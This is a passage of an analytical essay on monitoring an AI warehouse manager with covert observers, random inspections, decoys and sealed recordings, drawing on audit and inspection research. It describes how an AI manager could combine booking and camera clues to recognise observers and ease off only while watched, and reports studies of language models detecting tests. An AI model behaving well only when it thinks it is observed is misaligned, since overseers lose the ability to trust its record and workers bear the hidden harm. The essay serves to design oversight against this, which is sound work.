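Workers may behave differently around an observer even when the observer is disguised. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022) placed two doctors as covert observers in an intensive care unit in São Paulo. The doctors wore uniform, were not on clinical duty and had a cover story, and as far as they knew the staff never found out. An electronic system recorded 70.6 percent compliance while they were present and 40.3 percent when they were not. Technical problems with the equipment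 may explain some of the gap, but staff may also be more careful with an extra doctor in the room, whether or not they suspect an audit.

Staff also come to recognise covert observers. A hospital employee quoted in *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* said that staff did not recognise student auditors for about the first month, but then worked out who they were.

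An observer who stays for a month or so can take the job. They get the manager's targets and warnings like any other new hire, learn how three weeks at that pace affect their back, and may hear things that colleagues would never tell a visitor. The main drawback is that they see only one team. Suppose all the violations happen to one team in twenty, on every shift that team works. Thirty shifts drawn at random across the site would have a 79 percent chance of including at least one of that team's shifts, while an observer who spends thirty shifts with a single randomly chosen team has a 5 percent chance of being on that team.

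The operator should observe single random shifts to find out whether there is a problem and which team has it. It can then place an observer in that team for a few weeks to learn how the problem works.

### How many shifts

Let *p* be the share of shifts with a violation, *d* the chance that the observer notices it, and *n* the number of shifts drawn. Then:

*chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − p·d)ⁿ*

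If 5 percent of shifts contain a violation and observers always notice it, observing 59 randomly chosen shifts gives them a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation. If they notice only half of the violations, they need to observe 119 shifts for the same chance.

| Share of shifts with a violation | Shifts needed if observers always notice | Shifts needed if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
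| 20% | 14 | 29 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

Dividing 3 by *p·d* comes close to every figure in the table. The number of shifts to observe hardly depends on the size of the operation. A network with half a million shifts a year needs the same 59 observed shifts as a single large warehouse, but a shop like Andon Market, with perhaps one shift a day, would need an observer about every sixth day for a year.

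Finding no violations on 59 randomly chosen shifts doesn't prove that a site is safe. If 1 percent of a site's shifts had violations, observers would still find none 55 percent of the time. A few findings also give only a rough estimate of how often violations occur. Violations on 3 of 59 shifts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 14 percent.

The figure of 119 also assumes that observers have an even chance of noticing any violation. If they catch every skipped break but nobody tells them about pain, they will miss the pain however many shifts they watch. The safety office can look for such gaps by testing observers on staged violations. In Taiwan, both open and covert observers had to judge filmed scenes correctly at least 80 percent of the time before they could start.

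### Making violations unprofitable

Shadowing might also deter violations. In an inspection game, a model from economics, one party decides whether to break a rule and another decides how often to check. If *q* is the chance that an observer is present, *F* the penalty and *g* the gain from a violation, breaking the rule doesn't pay when:

*q · d · F > g*

In the earlier example of a hard-driven team, the expected penalty was 100 and the gain was 50. If the observer notices only half of the violations, the expected penalty falls to 50, the same as the gain, and the manager no longer has a reason to hold back.

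Deterring violations takes far more observation than discovering them. A warehouse with 40 teams that each work five shifts a week has 10,400 team shifts a year. Observing 119 of them is enough to find a violation that occurs in 5 percent of shifts, but each shift then has only a 1.1 percent chance of being observed. If observers notice half of the violations, the penalty has to exceed about 175 times the gain from a violation to deter it.

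No employer could fine a supervisor on that scale, but an operator can deduct any amount from a program's score. The effect of the deduction depends on how the manager works. A quota program that searches for the highest-scoring rota will respond if the score includes the expected deduction. A system still learning from its rewards will respond less reliably. At a 5 percent violation rate, the warehouse has 520 shifts with violations a year, of which observers would attend about six and catch three. The system would then learn from three very large penalties and about 517 violations that were rewarded. An agent built on a language model that nobody is retraining would receive the penalty only as text, and the operator would have to test whether it changes the agent's behavior.

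Retraining is better understood as a repair than as a threat. Developers change the model so that it stops giving the order in question, which helps even if the manager never anticipated being retrained. The threat of retraining works only on a system that in some sense prefers to stay as it is, and an operator shouldn't rely on the manager having that preference. Retraining may also teach the manager to avoid the violation only when somebody seems to be watching.

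The operator can also take away some of the manager's authority. If observers find skipped breaks, for example, a person could schedule all breaks for the next month. This protects workers even from a manager that doesn't respond to penalties. It also reduces output, so a manager rewarded for output loses some reward, but the operator loses output too and may keep finding reasons not to do it. It is safer to write down in advance which finding removes which power and have the safety officer apply the rule. A regulator could also fine the operator, since the operator sets the manager's objective.

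### Random or fixed dates

Fixed inspection dates encourage what economists call window dressing, in which the inspected party makes an effort just before the visit and relaxes afterwards. Random dates prevent this, but an inspector may end up visiting a place that somebody checked last week.

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out when each kind of inspection is better. In the model, a firm's quality switches between high and low over time, and effort makes high quality more likely. A regulator can learn the current quality only by paying for an inspection. The result becomes public and affects the firm's reputation, and therefore its profits.

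If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm, random inspections are best, with the same chance of a visit at every moment regardless of when the last one was. If it mainly wants information, a fixed schedule is best, because quality changes slowly and an inspection soon after the last one reveals little. When both matter, the best policy can combine the two. Each firm gets a period free of inspections after a visit. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the rest in a pool for random inspection.

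The inspection-free period would be a mistake for an AI manager. It works in the model because quality persists, so a firm that slacks during the period risks carrying low quality into the next inspection. But an AI manager can double the pace on Monday and restore it on Tuesday, and an observer on Wednesday would see nothing unusual. Giving each team one random visit per quarter accidentally creates such a period, because a team visited on 5 January is then unobserved until April. Every team should go back into the draw immediately after a visit, even if observers sometimes visit the same team two nights in a row.

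Reviews at fixed intervals suit conditions that nobody can change quickly, such as shelf height or the number of working hoists. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which American regulators require airlines to check at set intervals.

Ball (2023), in *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, models an agent whose work can bring a breakthrough sooner or delay a breakdown. Periodic inspections are best if the work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones if it mainly delays breakdowns. Preventing injuries mostly means delaying breakdowns, so this result also favours random visits.

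Fixed visit dates can work better than random ones even when the aim is compliance. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), the inspected party can report its own violations, and the inspector gets the most compliance by visiting on a predictable cycle and pausing visits while a reported violation lasts. An operator could try this with a manager that had a long record of reporting its own violations. Luna's log of 6 late arrivals out of 17 suggests that such a record may take a while to build.

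### Inspections in California, audits in Indonesia

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 others, matched by industry, region and, as closely as possible, size.

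In congressional testimony under the same title, Levine (2012) explained that the researchers counted compensation claims because inspectors often make a firm keep a fuller injury log. Its recorded injuries can therefore rise after a visit even if its actual injuries don't. At inspected firms, injuries fell by 9.4 percent and their cost by 26 percent relative to the comparison firms, apparently for at least five years. The researchers detected no loss of jobs or sales.

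The regulator chose firms to inspect at random, but the comparison was not fully random. According to the Department of Labor's review of the study, the researchers did not have the list the regulator had drawn from, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. The department rates the evidence as moderate.

A later study used a true lottery among 13,251 hazardous workplaces that were eligible for federal inspection between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports that being selected for inspection reduced injuries serious enough to cause days off work by 3 percent over about four years. The reduction was 4 percent at the workplaces inspectors actually visited. Neither result quite reached statistical significance. The published paper, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness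 through Better Targeting*, reports 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. The longer period may explain part of the difference, as may the way each analysis handled comparison workplaces that were inspected anyway. Overall, random inspections seem to have a real but modest benefit.

These studies measure what happens after an inspector visits. As Levine told Congress, the California study can't show whether the *threat* of a visit made other workplaces safer. The studies are therefore better evidence for shadowing as a way to find and fix hazards than as a deterrent.

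*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested the threat of an audit in a study of 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Each village started with about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. After the villages received their budgets but before they began building, officials in randomly chosen subdistricts learned that auditors would definitely come and would present their findings at a public meeting. Olken's own engineers later dug up samples of each road, estimated its actual cost and compared that with the village's accounts.

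About 28 percent of the spending on the main items was missing in villages that were not promised an audit, and about 19 percent in villages that were. The effect was similar whether auditors had already visited during construction or were still to come, so the threat of an audit probably mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. In the deterrence formula, *q* was 1, but *d* and *F* were small. The auditors found something wrong in 90 percent of villages, but mostly faulty procedures such as incomplete receipts, and village officials rarely faced prosecution. The audits had the most effect where the village head was up for re-election within two years and so had more to lose.

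Officials may also have switched to a form of corruption the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road. Olken thinks this was probably a substitute form of corruption, though he doesn't rule out that officials wanted workers they could trust. A manager penalised for skipped breaks might likewise cut the time for handovers, so the observer's form needs space for problems it doesn't list.

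The audits were announced and certain, so the experiment does not test random timing. The audits' effect also depended on people who had to face their neighbours and voters, which an AI manager does not have to do. An operator therefore can't assume that announcing observers will improve the manager's behaviour by close to a third.

The audits may also have weakened another safeguard. Olken had invited residents of some villages to meetings about the project, sometimes with anonymous comment forms. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed his data and found that these measures substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but that the effect vanished in audited villages. Workers who hear that observers are coming might likewise rely on them to report problems and complain less themselves. The operator should check whether complaints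 drop when shadowing starts, and should not assume that a drop means conditions have improved.

### Which teams to visit more often

Johnson and colleagues estimate that the federal regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they were likely to prevent the most. Visiting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. An operator could therefore send observers more often to teams that have many injuries, have many new workers or handle heavy goods.

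The safety office shouldn't send observers only to high-risk teams, since nobody would then be checking how the manager treats the others. If 10 of a warehouse's 40 teams are high-risk and each is three times as likely to be visited as any other team, they will receive half of all visits. If observers find violations on 12 percent of shifts in those teams and 2 percent in the others, the raw average is 7 percent. The true rate across the warehouse is 4.5 percent, because the high-risk teams work only a quarter of the shifts. The safety office has to correct for this before it compares sites or years.

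### Cost and consent

If an observer's shift costs a hypothetical $500 including the report, 119 shifts cost about $60,000 a year, or $60 per worker in a warehouse of 1,000. By comparison, a federal inspection in the lottery cost the government about $3,400. An operator with fifty sites under the same manager could spread the 119 shifts among them. This would show how the manager generally behaves, but two or three visits per site could easily miss a single bad warehouse.

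Amateurs can be much cheaper. Students who observed covertly in the Taiwanese hospital study earned 30 cents per observation, so the 26,941 observations would have cost about $8,000. But paying per observation gives observers a reason to invent some, so an operator would do better to pay by the shift.

A covert observer deceives the workers, even though the purpose is to check on the manager. Ethics committees approved both hospital studies that used undercover observers. In Taiwan the covert observers signed consent forms, while in São Paulo the committee waived consent. But watching somebody clean their hands takes a few seconds, whereas a covert co-worker spends ten hours with people and may hear about their health, their debts and what they think of the union.

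The operator can get workers' general consent to observation without revealing when a particular visit will happen. It can tell everyone, at hiring and every year after, that observers may join any shift unannounced, and explain what they record. Workers' representatives should approve the form observers fill in and be able to inspect completed copies. The notice reveals little that needs to stay secret, since unannounced visits can deter the manager only if it has been told they may happen.

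Observers should not record anything about union activity, and the operator should never use their findings to discipline workers. If a picker gets a warning because an observer saw him climb the shelving, workers will hide how they really work from the next observer.

Open observation should come first. Covert observation is easier to justify if, judging by the gate's log or the injury lists, openly observed shifts seem atypical. At the end of a covert shift, the observer could tell the team who she is and let people strike out anything they said. She could not return to that site undercover, so the operator would need a large pool of observers. Working undercover for several weeks is harder to defend, because colleagues may come to regard the observer as a friend. One compromise is to tell the team but not the manager, though a single message in the work chat could reveal the observer.

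The covert observer also needs protection. If the manager tells her to lift a 50-pound box alone, she must be free to refuse, even though a real new hire might feel obliged to lift it and her refusal might make the manager suspicious.

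## When the manager can tell who is observing

A random draw hides the date of a visit, but the manager may still recognise the observer when she arrives and demand less of the team she is watching until she leaves.

### What recognition does to the figures

Suppose violations occur on 20 percent of a warehouse's ordinary shifts. The manager recognises three-quarters of observers and behaves well whenever it does. Observers therefore see violations only on the quarter of shadowed shifts where they go unnoticed, and there at the usual rate. If *v* is the ordinary violation rate and *r* is the share of observers that the manager recognises:

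*rate on shadowed shifts = v × (1 − r) = 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%*

| Observers the manager recognises | Violations on shadowed shifts | Shifts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 14 |
| Half | 10% | 29 |
| Three-quarters | 5% | 59 |
| Nine in ten | 2% | 149 |
| All | 0% | No number is enough |

Shadowing more shifts makes it more likely that somebody sees a violation, but it doesn't correct the measured violation rate. A thousand shadowed shifts would only make the operator more confident in the wrong figure of 5 percent. The operator could recover the true rate by dividing the measured rate by 1 − *r*, but it normally doesn't know *r*. If the rate on shadowed shifts fell from 20 percent last year to 5 percent this year, the manager may have started breaking the rules less often or learned to spot observers.

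Recognition also removes most of the deterrent. In the earlier example, with an observer on one shift in ten, the manager held back because the expected penalty for driving the team hard was 100 and the gain was 50. If it recognises three-quarters of observers, the chance that one is present on a shift where it has noticed nobody is:

*(0.10 × 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.10 × 0.75) = 2.7%*

With a penalty of 1,000, the expected cost on those shifts is only 27, so driving the team hard pays again.

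### Why an AI manager is well placed to notice

A human supervisor may also suspect that an unfamiliar worker is an observer, but sees only some of the evidence. An AI manager that hires has the worker's application, one that schedules shifts has a record of how often she works, and one with cameras can detect that she keeps looking at other people's stations. Luna hired workers, scheduled their shifts and monitored them by camera at Andon Market, though nothing suggests that it ever looked for observers.

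A manager can combine weak clues to pick out likely observers. Suppose 100 observers a year join a warehouse as agency workers, alongside 2,000 ordinary ones. If 90 percent of the observers are booked for a single shift, compared with 5 percent of the ordinary workers, then 90 observers and 100 ordinary workers have single-shift bookings. A person with such a booking has a 47 percent chance of being an observer. If that person also shows a second, unrelated clue that is ten times as common among observers, the chance rises to 90 percent. A manager that runs fifty sites may also recognize an observer it has seen before.

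A quota program could also learn by trial and error to lower its quotas whenever the rota includes a one-night booking. The operator can remove some clues, for instance by having people outside production hire all agency staff and by switching off face matching, but it can't hide the rota from a manager that writes it.

### What people have done when they could recognise monitoring

Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI manager treats a team better when it recognises an observer. Good records exist of what firms and governments have done in a similar position, and what they recognised varied from case to case.

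To save money, many American air-pollution monitoring sites measure airborne particles only one day in six, on a calendar that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data and found that pollution around 1,193 such sites was 1.6 percent lower on monitored days than on other days.

The gap was larger than this average when more was at stake. It exceeded 7 percent when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the level of the annual standard, and it was close to zero when recent air had been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors that ran on the same one-day-in-six schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. After a monitor closed, the gap there disappeared. Local governments seem to have been involved, since they were 10 percent more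 likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day.

An AI manager might likewise ease off only when another bad report would lead to a penalty. An operator looking for signs that the manager recognizes observers should therefore focus on teams close to a penalty, because a yearly average could hide the effect.

At the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010, people on the surface routinely warned those underground when inspectors reached the property, the federal mine regulator, MSHA, found. Such warnings are illegal. Miners could then fix or hide hazards, and the company changed the ventilation in areas that the inspectors planned to visit. The mine's superintendent, Gary May, admitted to conspiring to do this, according to the US Department of Labor. Massey Energy, the parent company, had denied giving illegal warnings.

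Inspectors need time to travel from a mine's office to the coalface, which gives the mine a head start. The Maine newspaper Portland Press Herald put it at anywhere from 10 minutes to more than an hour. ISHN's *Prior notice of federal inspectors on mine property prohibited, stresses MSHA bulletin* describes how inspectors at four other mines responded by taking over the phones on arrival. A warehouse is smaller than a coal mine, but an AI manager needs far less time to react. If a camera at the car park shows it a visitor, it can send the pickers easier instructions before she enters the building. Nobody can take over the channel it uses to send those instructions without stopping the work.

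When Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permission in December 2014, it used a program called Greyball to identify city officials and deny them rides. The program drew on about a dozen signals, such as how often someone opened the app near municipal offices, which credit card they used and what they had posted on social media (Hot Air's *A slimy example of Uber’s regulator-evading software* (2017)). It could show suspected officials cars that did not exist. Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and denied 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. Uber acknowledged the program after The New York Times exposed it and said that it would stop using it against regulators, according to Fortune (2017).

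A company can identify sixteen officials one by one, which is a reason to use a large and changing pool of observers. The Portland officers had a clue that something was wrong, because one of them booked four cars outside a concert hall in half an hour and all four drivers cancelled. An observer would have no such clue if the manager recognised them and gave them a pleasant shift.

Software in about 590,000 Volkswagen diesel cars sold in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year, detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only then, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. This case corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where *r* is 1 and every test finds nothing. The agency issued its first notice of violation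 in September 2015 and announced within a week that its inspection programmes would begin screening for such devices.

A standard test is easy to recognise because it is the same each time. Observers create a similar pattern when they always count picks for five minutes and ask the same questions at the end of a shift. They can vary the order and timing of these tasks and still record the same information on the form.

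In all four cases, people decided to evade the monitoring or built something to evade it. The cases are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI manager would try to do the same, but they suggest that it would need little information to do so.

### Patients who aren't patients

Health researchers have sent trained people into clinics to pose as patients. A systematic review, *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, found three reports that measured how often doctors detected them, and the rate was about 3 percent. If an AI manager detected observers at the same rate and committed no violations in front of those it detected, a true violation rate of 20 percent would be measured as 19.4 percent, a difference small enough for an operator to ignore.

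The low figure may partly reflect how researchers count detections. In a study of online doctors in China, ten trained people made the visits and no doctor voiced any suspicion, so the researchers recorded a detection rate of zero (*Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*). A doctor who had doubts but didn't mention them would have counted as fooled. *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices* describes a better method, which at least invites people to report their suspicions. Pharmacists phoned the researchers whenever they suspected a visit and gave the date, time and drug. An AI manager doesn't have to mention its suspicions either, so an operator can't measure how often it recognizes observers by waiting for it to report them.

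Doctors also have a harder task than an AI manager, because they see many strangers briefly each day and have no particular reason to suspect any of them. A covert co-worker spends a whole shift in front of the cameras. The hospital staff who identified the student auditors after about a month are probably a closer comparison.

Still, how researchers choose and train these people is worth copying. The Chinese study excluded medical students because their knowledge might affect how the doctor behaved. A study in Pakistan recruited ordinary members of the public instead of professional actors, trained 32 of them over two months and kept 23 (*Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*). For a warehouse, that means recruiting people who already do agency work and teaching them to observe, because a safety specialist who has never picked an order will look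 like a specialist rather than a worker.

### How often AI models recognise tests

Language models can often tell a test from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on how reliably they ranked tests above real conversations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among each of the three commercial developers' models, the newest did best.

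A model that can recognize a test when asked may never consider the possibility otherwise, so developers also measure how often a model brings it up unprompted. According to the same paper, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that this rate rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The safety group Apollo Research found that an earlier Claude model reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs on one kind of test.

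Some models rarely make such remarks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six openly available models and found no sign of them in at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In June 2026 Anthropic described the rates of such recognition in its Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized". Researchers examined the internal activity as well as the words of an earlier version, Mythos Preview, and concluded that it considered the possibility of being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests (hugobowne, in *Evaluation Awareness*).

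It is less clear whether recognising a test changes what a model does, and the effects reported so far are fairly small. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of test recognition and saw "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, mostly going along with harmful requests. One innocent explanation is that noticing when a request looks staged may be part of how the model spots misuse. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported only modest effects on behaviour, but called the trend worth watching.

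An operator can't use any of these percentages as *r*, because they come from tests. A test is usually entirely artificial, which gives a model many clues. On a shadowed shift, the orders, boxes and sore backs are real, and only one worker's reason for being there is artificial. That should make an observer harder to recognise than a test, though a manager with months of staff records also has more evidence than a model reading one transcript. The figures are more useful as a reason not to approve an AI manager on the basis of tests alone.

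A manager that behaves well when it detects an observer will also behave well on ordinary shifts that it mistakes for observed ones. Suppose it correctly flags 80 percent of shadowed shifts and wrongly flags 20 percent of ordinary ones, which is about what a score of 0.89 would allow. If observers attend 1 shift in 100, only about 4 percent of the flagged shifts are actually observed, but the manager would behave well on all of them, including a fifth of ordinary shifts. Decoys are a way to cause more of these mistakes.

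### Decoys

A decoy is a sign of observation, such as a one-night agency booking or a visitor with a clipboard, on a shift that nobody is observing. The best decoys are real agency workers whom the safety office hires exactly as it hires its observers.

Suppose observers attend 100 of 10,000 shifts, and the manager notices a telltale sign on 75 of those 100. With the same gain and penalty as before, it behaves well only when it puts the chance of an observer above 5 percent. If the sign appears only on observed shifts, the manager behaves well on those 75 shifts. The table shows what happens as the safety office adds decoys by placing the same sign on ordinary shifts.

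| Decoy shifts | Chance that the sign means an observer | What the manager does when it sees the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Holds back, on 75 shifts |
| 1,400 | 5.1% | Holds back, on 1,475 shifts |
| 2,000 | 3.6% | Ignores it |

If the manager would otherwise break a rule on a fifth of shifts, 1,400 decoys prevent about 280 violations. With 2,000 decoys the workers lose that protection, but the observers become more accurate because the manager no longer changes its behaviour for them. They see violations on 20 percent of shifts instead of 5 percent. If an operator adds decoys and the violation rate jumps on shadowed shifts, the manager was probably recognising the observers.

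A language model may not weigh the odds like this. It might behave well at any hint of observation, so that more decoys always help, or it might stop responding after a few false alarms. Nobody seems to have tested decoys on one. The nearest evidence is Zou's finding that the pollution gap was less than 0.3 percent, and not statistically significant, at sites that measured one day in three. But those sites used real monitoring, not decoys, and Zou still found signs of a response at the ones with no daily monitor nearby.

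Decoys stop working if the manager learns to tell them from observers. The manager can do this if a penalty follows some one-night bookings within a day and never follows others. It helps to send findings in monthly batches and to wait until each agency worker has clocked on before telling her whether she is to observe or just work.

The drawback for workers is that they can't tell decoys from observers either. In the example, they would have reason to feel watched on about 15 times as many shifts, though nobody records anything on most of those shifts. The operator should tell them that decoys exist and that a decoy takes no notes. Some workers will still be more guarded with every new colleague, and deleting files won't undo that.

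### Drawing the shift after it has ended

An observer has to be present during the shift, which always gives the manager something to recognise. If the safety office chooses which shift to check after it has ended, the manager can't detect the choice while the work is going on. Portland already does something similar with paperwork. About once a week, the city randomly selects a group of drivers and asks the ride-hailing companies for all the records they used to approve those drivers.

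With recordings, the procedure could go as follows:

1. A separate system records the manager's instructions, the release gate's log and the camera footage on every shift.
2. When the shift ends, the system locks the files with a key that only an outside body holds. It also sends that body a fingerprint, a short code computed from the files that would no longer match if anybody altered them.
3. A few days later, the outside body draws some shifts at random and opens those files.
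4. It deletes the others unopened.

Even if the manager knows every detail of this procedure and has full access to the inspectors' calendar, it cannot tell which shifts matter, because nobody has chosen them yet.

The manager can still influence what the recording contains. An instruction that reaches a picker through a colleague leaves no trace, and a camera may be off when it matters. Such gaps can be deliberate. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents evidence that some pollution monitors were shut down strategically. The operator of the Upper Big Branch coal mine kept two sets of books and entered some hazards only in the set that inspectors never saw.

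Reviewers should therefore count a missing recording as a finding. Suppose violations occur on 20 percent of shifts and half of those recordings are missing. Of every 100 shifts, 90 have a complete recording and 10 of these show a violation, so reviewers who ignore the gaps get a rate of 11 percent. If they count the 10 gaps as well, they get 20. (Some gaps will be ordinary breakdowns, so they should investigate before anybody deducts points.)

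To examine 119 shifts out of 10,400, the operator has to record everybody on all of them, which is a serious intrusion on their privacy. About 99 percent of what it collects serves only to prevent the manager from knowing which shifts will be examined. A supervisor looking for grounds to fire someone, or a lawyer in an injury case, may also be tempted to use the recordings. The operator can reduce the harm by sealing only the manager's own messages and the gate's log, without camera footage. Those records would still reveal a dangerous written order, but not what the picker did about it.

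The outside body can interview workers instead of recording them. It randomly picks a shift that ended the day before and phones everyone who worked it, using numbers from payroll. It asks about specific events, such as missed breaks and orders that seemed unsafe. Because it calls the whole team, no one has to explain why they were chosen. Workers can refuse to take part.

This works only if people are willing to talk. In about four years before the explosion, MSHA received no complaints about conditions underground at Upper Big Branch, although it ran a free anonymous hotline. Managers had told miners that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk. After the disaster, investigators interviewed 269 people and learned about the warnings, the threats and the second set of books. Asking workers directly can evidently reveal what a hotline doesn't, but those interviews took place after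 29 deaths and during a federal investigation. A routine phone call is a less serious occasion, and a frightened picker may say that everything is fine. Garbling survey answers, which increased reporting of harassment in Bangladesh, could help here too.

To influence these interviews, a manager would have to persuade workers on every shift, because it doesn't know which shift the callers will ask about. Its messages to those workers may reveal the attempt.

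### Comparing clinic visits after shadowed and ordinary shifts

The operator can also check whether the manager behaves differently when it could recognise the observers. In audits since April 2015, Portland compared drivers its officers had hailed through the app, where a company could have recognised the officers, with drivers they had walked up to at the airport. The city found no marked difference, but cautioned that it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative". Zou used satellites for the same purpose, to measure the air on days when the official monitors were off.

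A warehouse could compare clinic visits in the week after shadowed shifts with those in the week after ordinary ones. If the safety office chooses the shadowed shifts at random, the two groups should differ only in whether an observer was present. Fewer visits after shadowed shifts would suggest that the manager had pushed those teams less hard.

Suppose 6 percent of workers visit a clinic in the week after a shift with a violation, and 2 percent after a shift without one. Using the violation rates from the beginning of this section:

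*ordinary shifts: 0.20 × 6% + 0.80 × 2% = 2.8%*

*shadowed shifts: 0.05 × 6% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.2%*

The observers' reports alone would have put the violation rate at 5 percent. The clinic figures show that something is wrong with those reports and, in principle, how large the error is. If the manager recognised every observer, the shadowed rate would fall to 2 percent. It has fallen by 0.6 of the possible 0.8 percentage points, so the manager is recognising about 75 percent of observers. In practice, few operators would know the 2 percent figure, because to measure it they would need a set of shifts they were sure contained no violations.

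The bigger difficulty is that 119 shadowed shifts are too few. With teams of twelve, they would lead to about 31 clinic visits where the ordinary rate predicts 40, and a shortfall of nine could easily be chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, the safety office would need around 460 shadowed shifts, and more if injuries cluster within teams. That would take about four years at one warehouse, or one year at four warehouses under the same manager.

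A manager that keeps workers away from the clinic weakens the comparison but doesn't necessarily bias it. If it deters half of all visits, the rates fall to 1.4 and 1.1 percent. Their ratio stays the same, but detecting the difference takes about twice as many shifts. The comparison becomes biased if the manager deters visits only after ordinary shifts, which would make the two rates look more alike than they are. Records from an outside clinic are therefore safer.

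A real difference in clinic visits may have causes other than the manager. The pickers may have recognised the observer and worked more carefully, or she may have stopped a dangerous job before it hurt somebody. The manager's messages can help separate these explanations, because a manager that eased off should have given different orders on the shadowed shifts. If its orders were the same, the workers probably changed their own behaviour.

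This comparison needs no extra observation, but it does require linking medical records to shift records. A worker who saw a doctor about her back may not want her employer's safety programme to know which night she hurt it, so an outside body should do the linking, as with the injury lists. With only about 30 visits a year after shadowed shifts, the operator may have to accept a single result for the whole site.

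## Who runs the monitors and how their readings are compared

Even if the AI manager doesn't control the monitors, someone has to buy the release gate, hire the observers and pay the clinic. In most warehouses that would be the operator, which also profits when people work faster.

In a hypothetical warehouse, 200 pickers each work 60 shifts of nine working hours a quarter, or 108,000 hours in all. If they would otherwise average 250 items an hour, a cap of 216 reduces output by 34 picks per worker per hour, or about 3.7 million a quarter. At a hypothetical profit of 5 cents a pick, the operator loses about $184,000 a quarter. It can recover that money without the AI manager's help by choosing a gate maker that is slow to fix dead sensors, replacing a clinic that refers too many people to doctors, or telling the safety office that there is no money for observers this year. The operator is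 therefore a potential source of common-cause failure, since it can weaken all three safeguards in a single budget meeting.

This can happen without anyone falsifying anything. Suppose half of all monitoring contractors are strict, and at each renewal the operator has an even chance of replacing a strict one with a contractor picked at random. After three renewals, only 21 percent of its contractors are strict. Internal reviewers face similar pressure. Amazon's Core AI team, whatever the merits of its review, worked for the company whose pace was in question.

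### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

The best evidence on this problem comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

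The researchers randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system:

1. A lottery assigned each plant its auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

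Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles. For 73 percent of plants, they reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading attracts little attention. Repeat measurements showed that 59 percent of plants were over the limit.

Accurate readings can also cluster just below a limit. A plant that wanted to save money might clean up just enough to pass, and a working release gate would produce a similar cluster by holding fast pickers at 216. In Gujarat, repeat measurements showed that the cluster was false.

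The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed.

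Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes mattered most, because they introduced all four together. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. They estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor could also have kept the extra fee and carried on inventing numbers. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, but without a randomised comparison they can't confirm that the pay change caused the jump.

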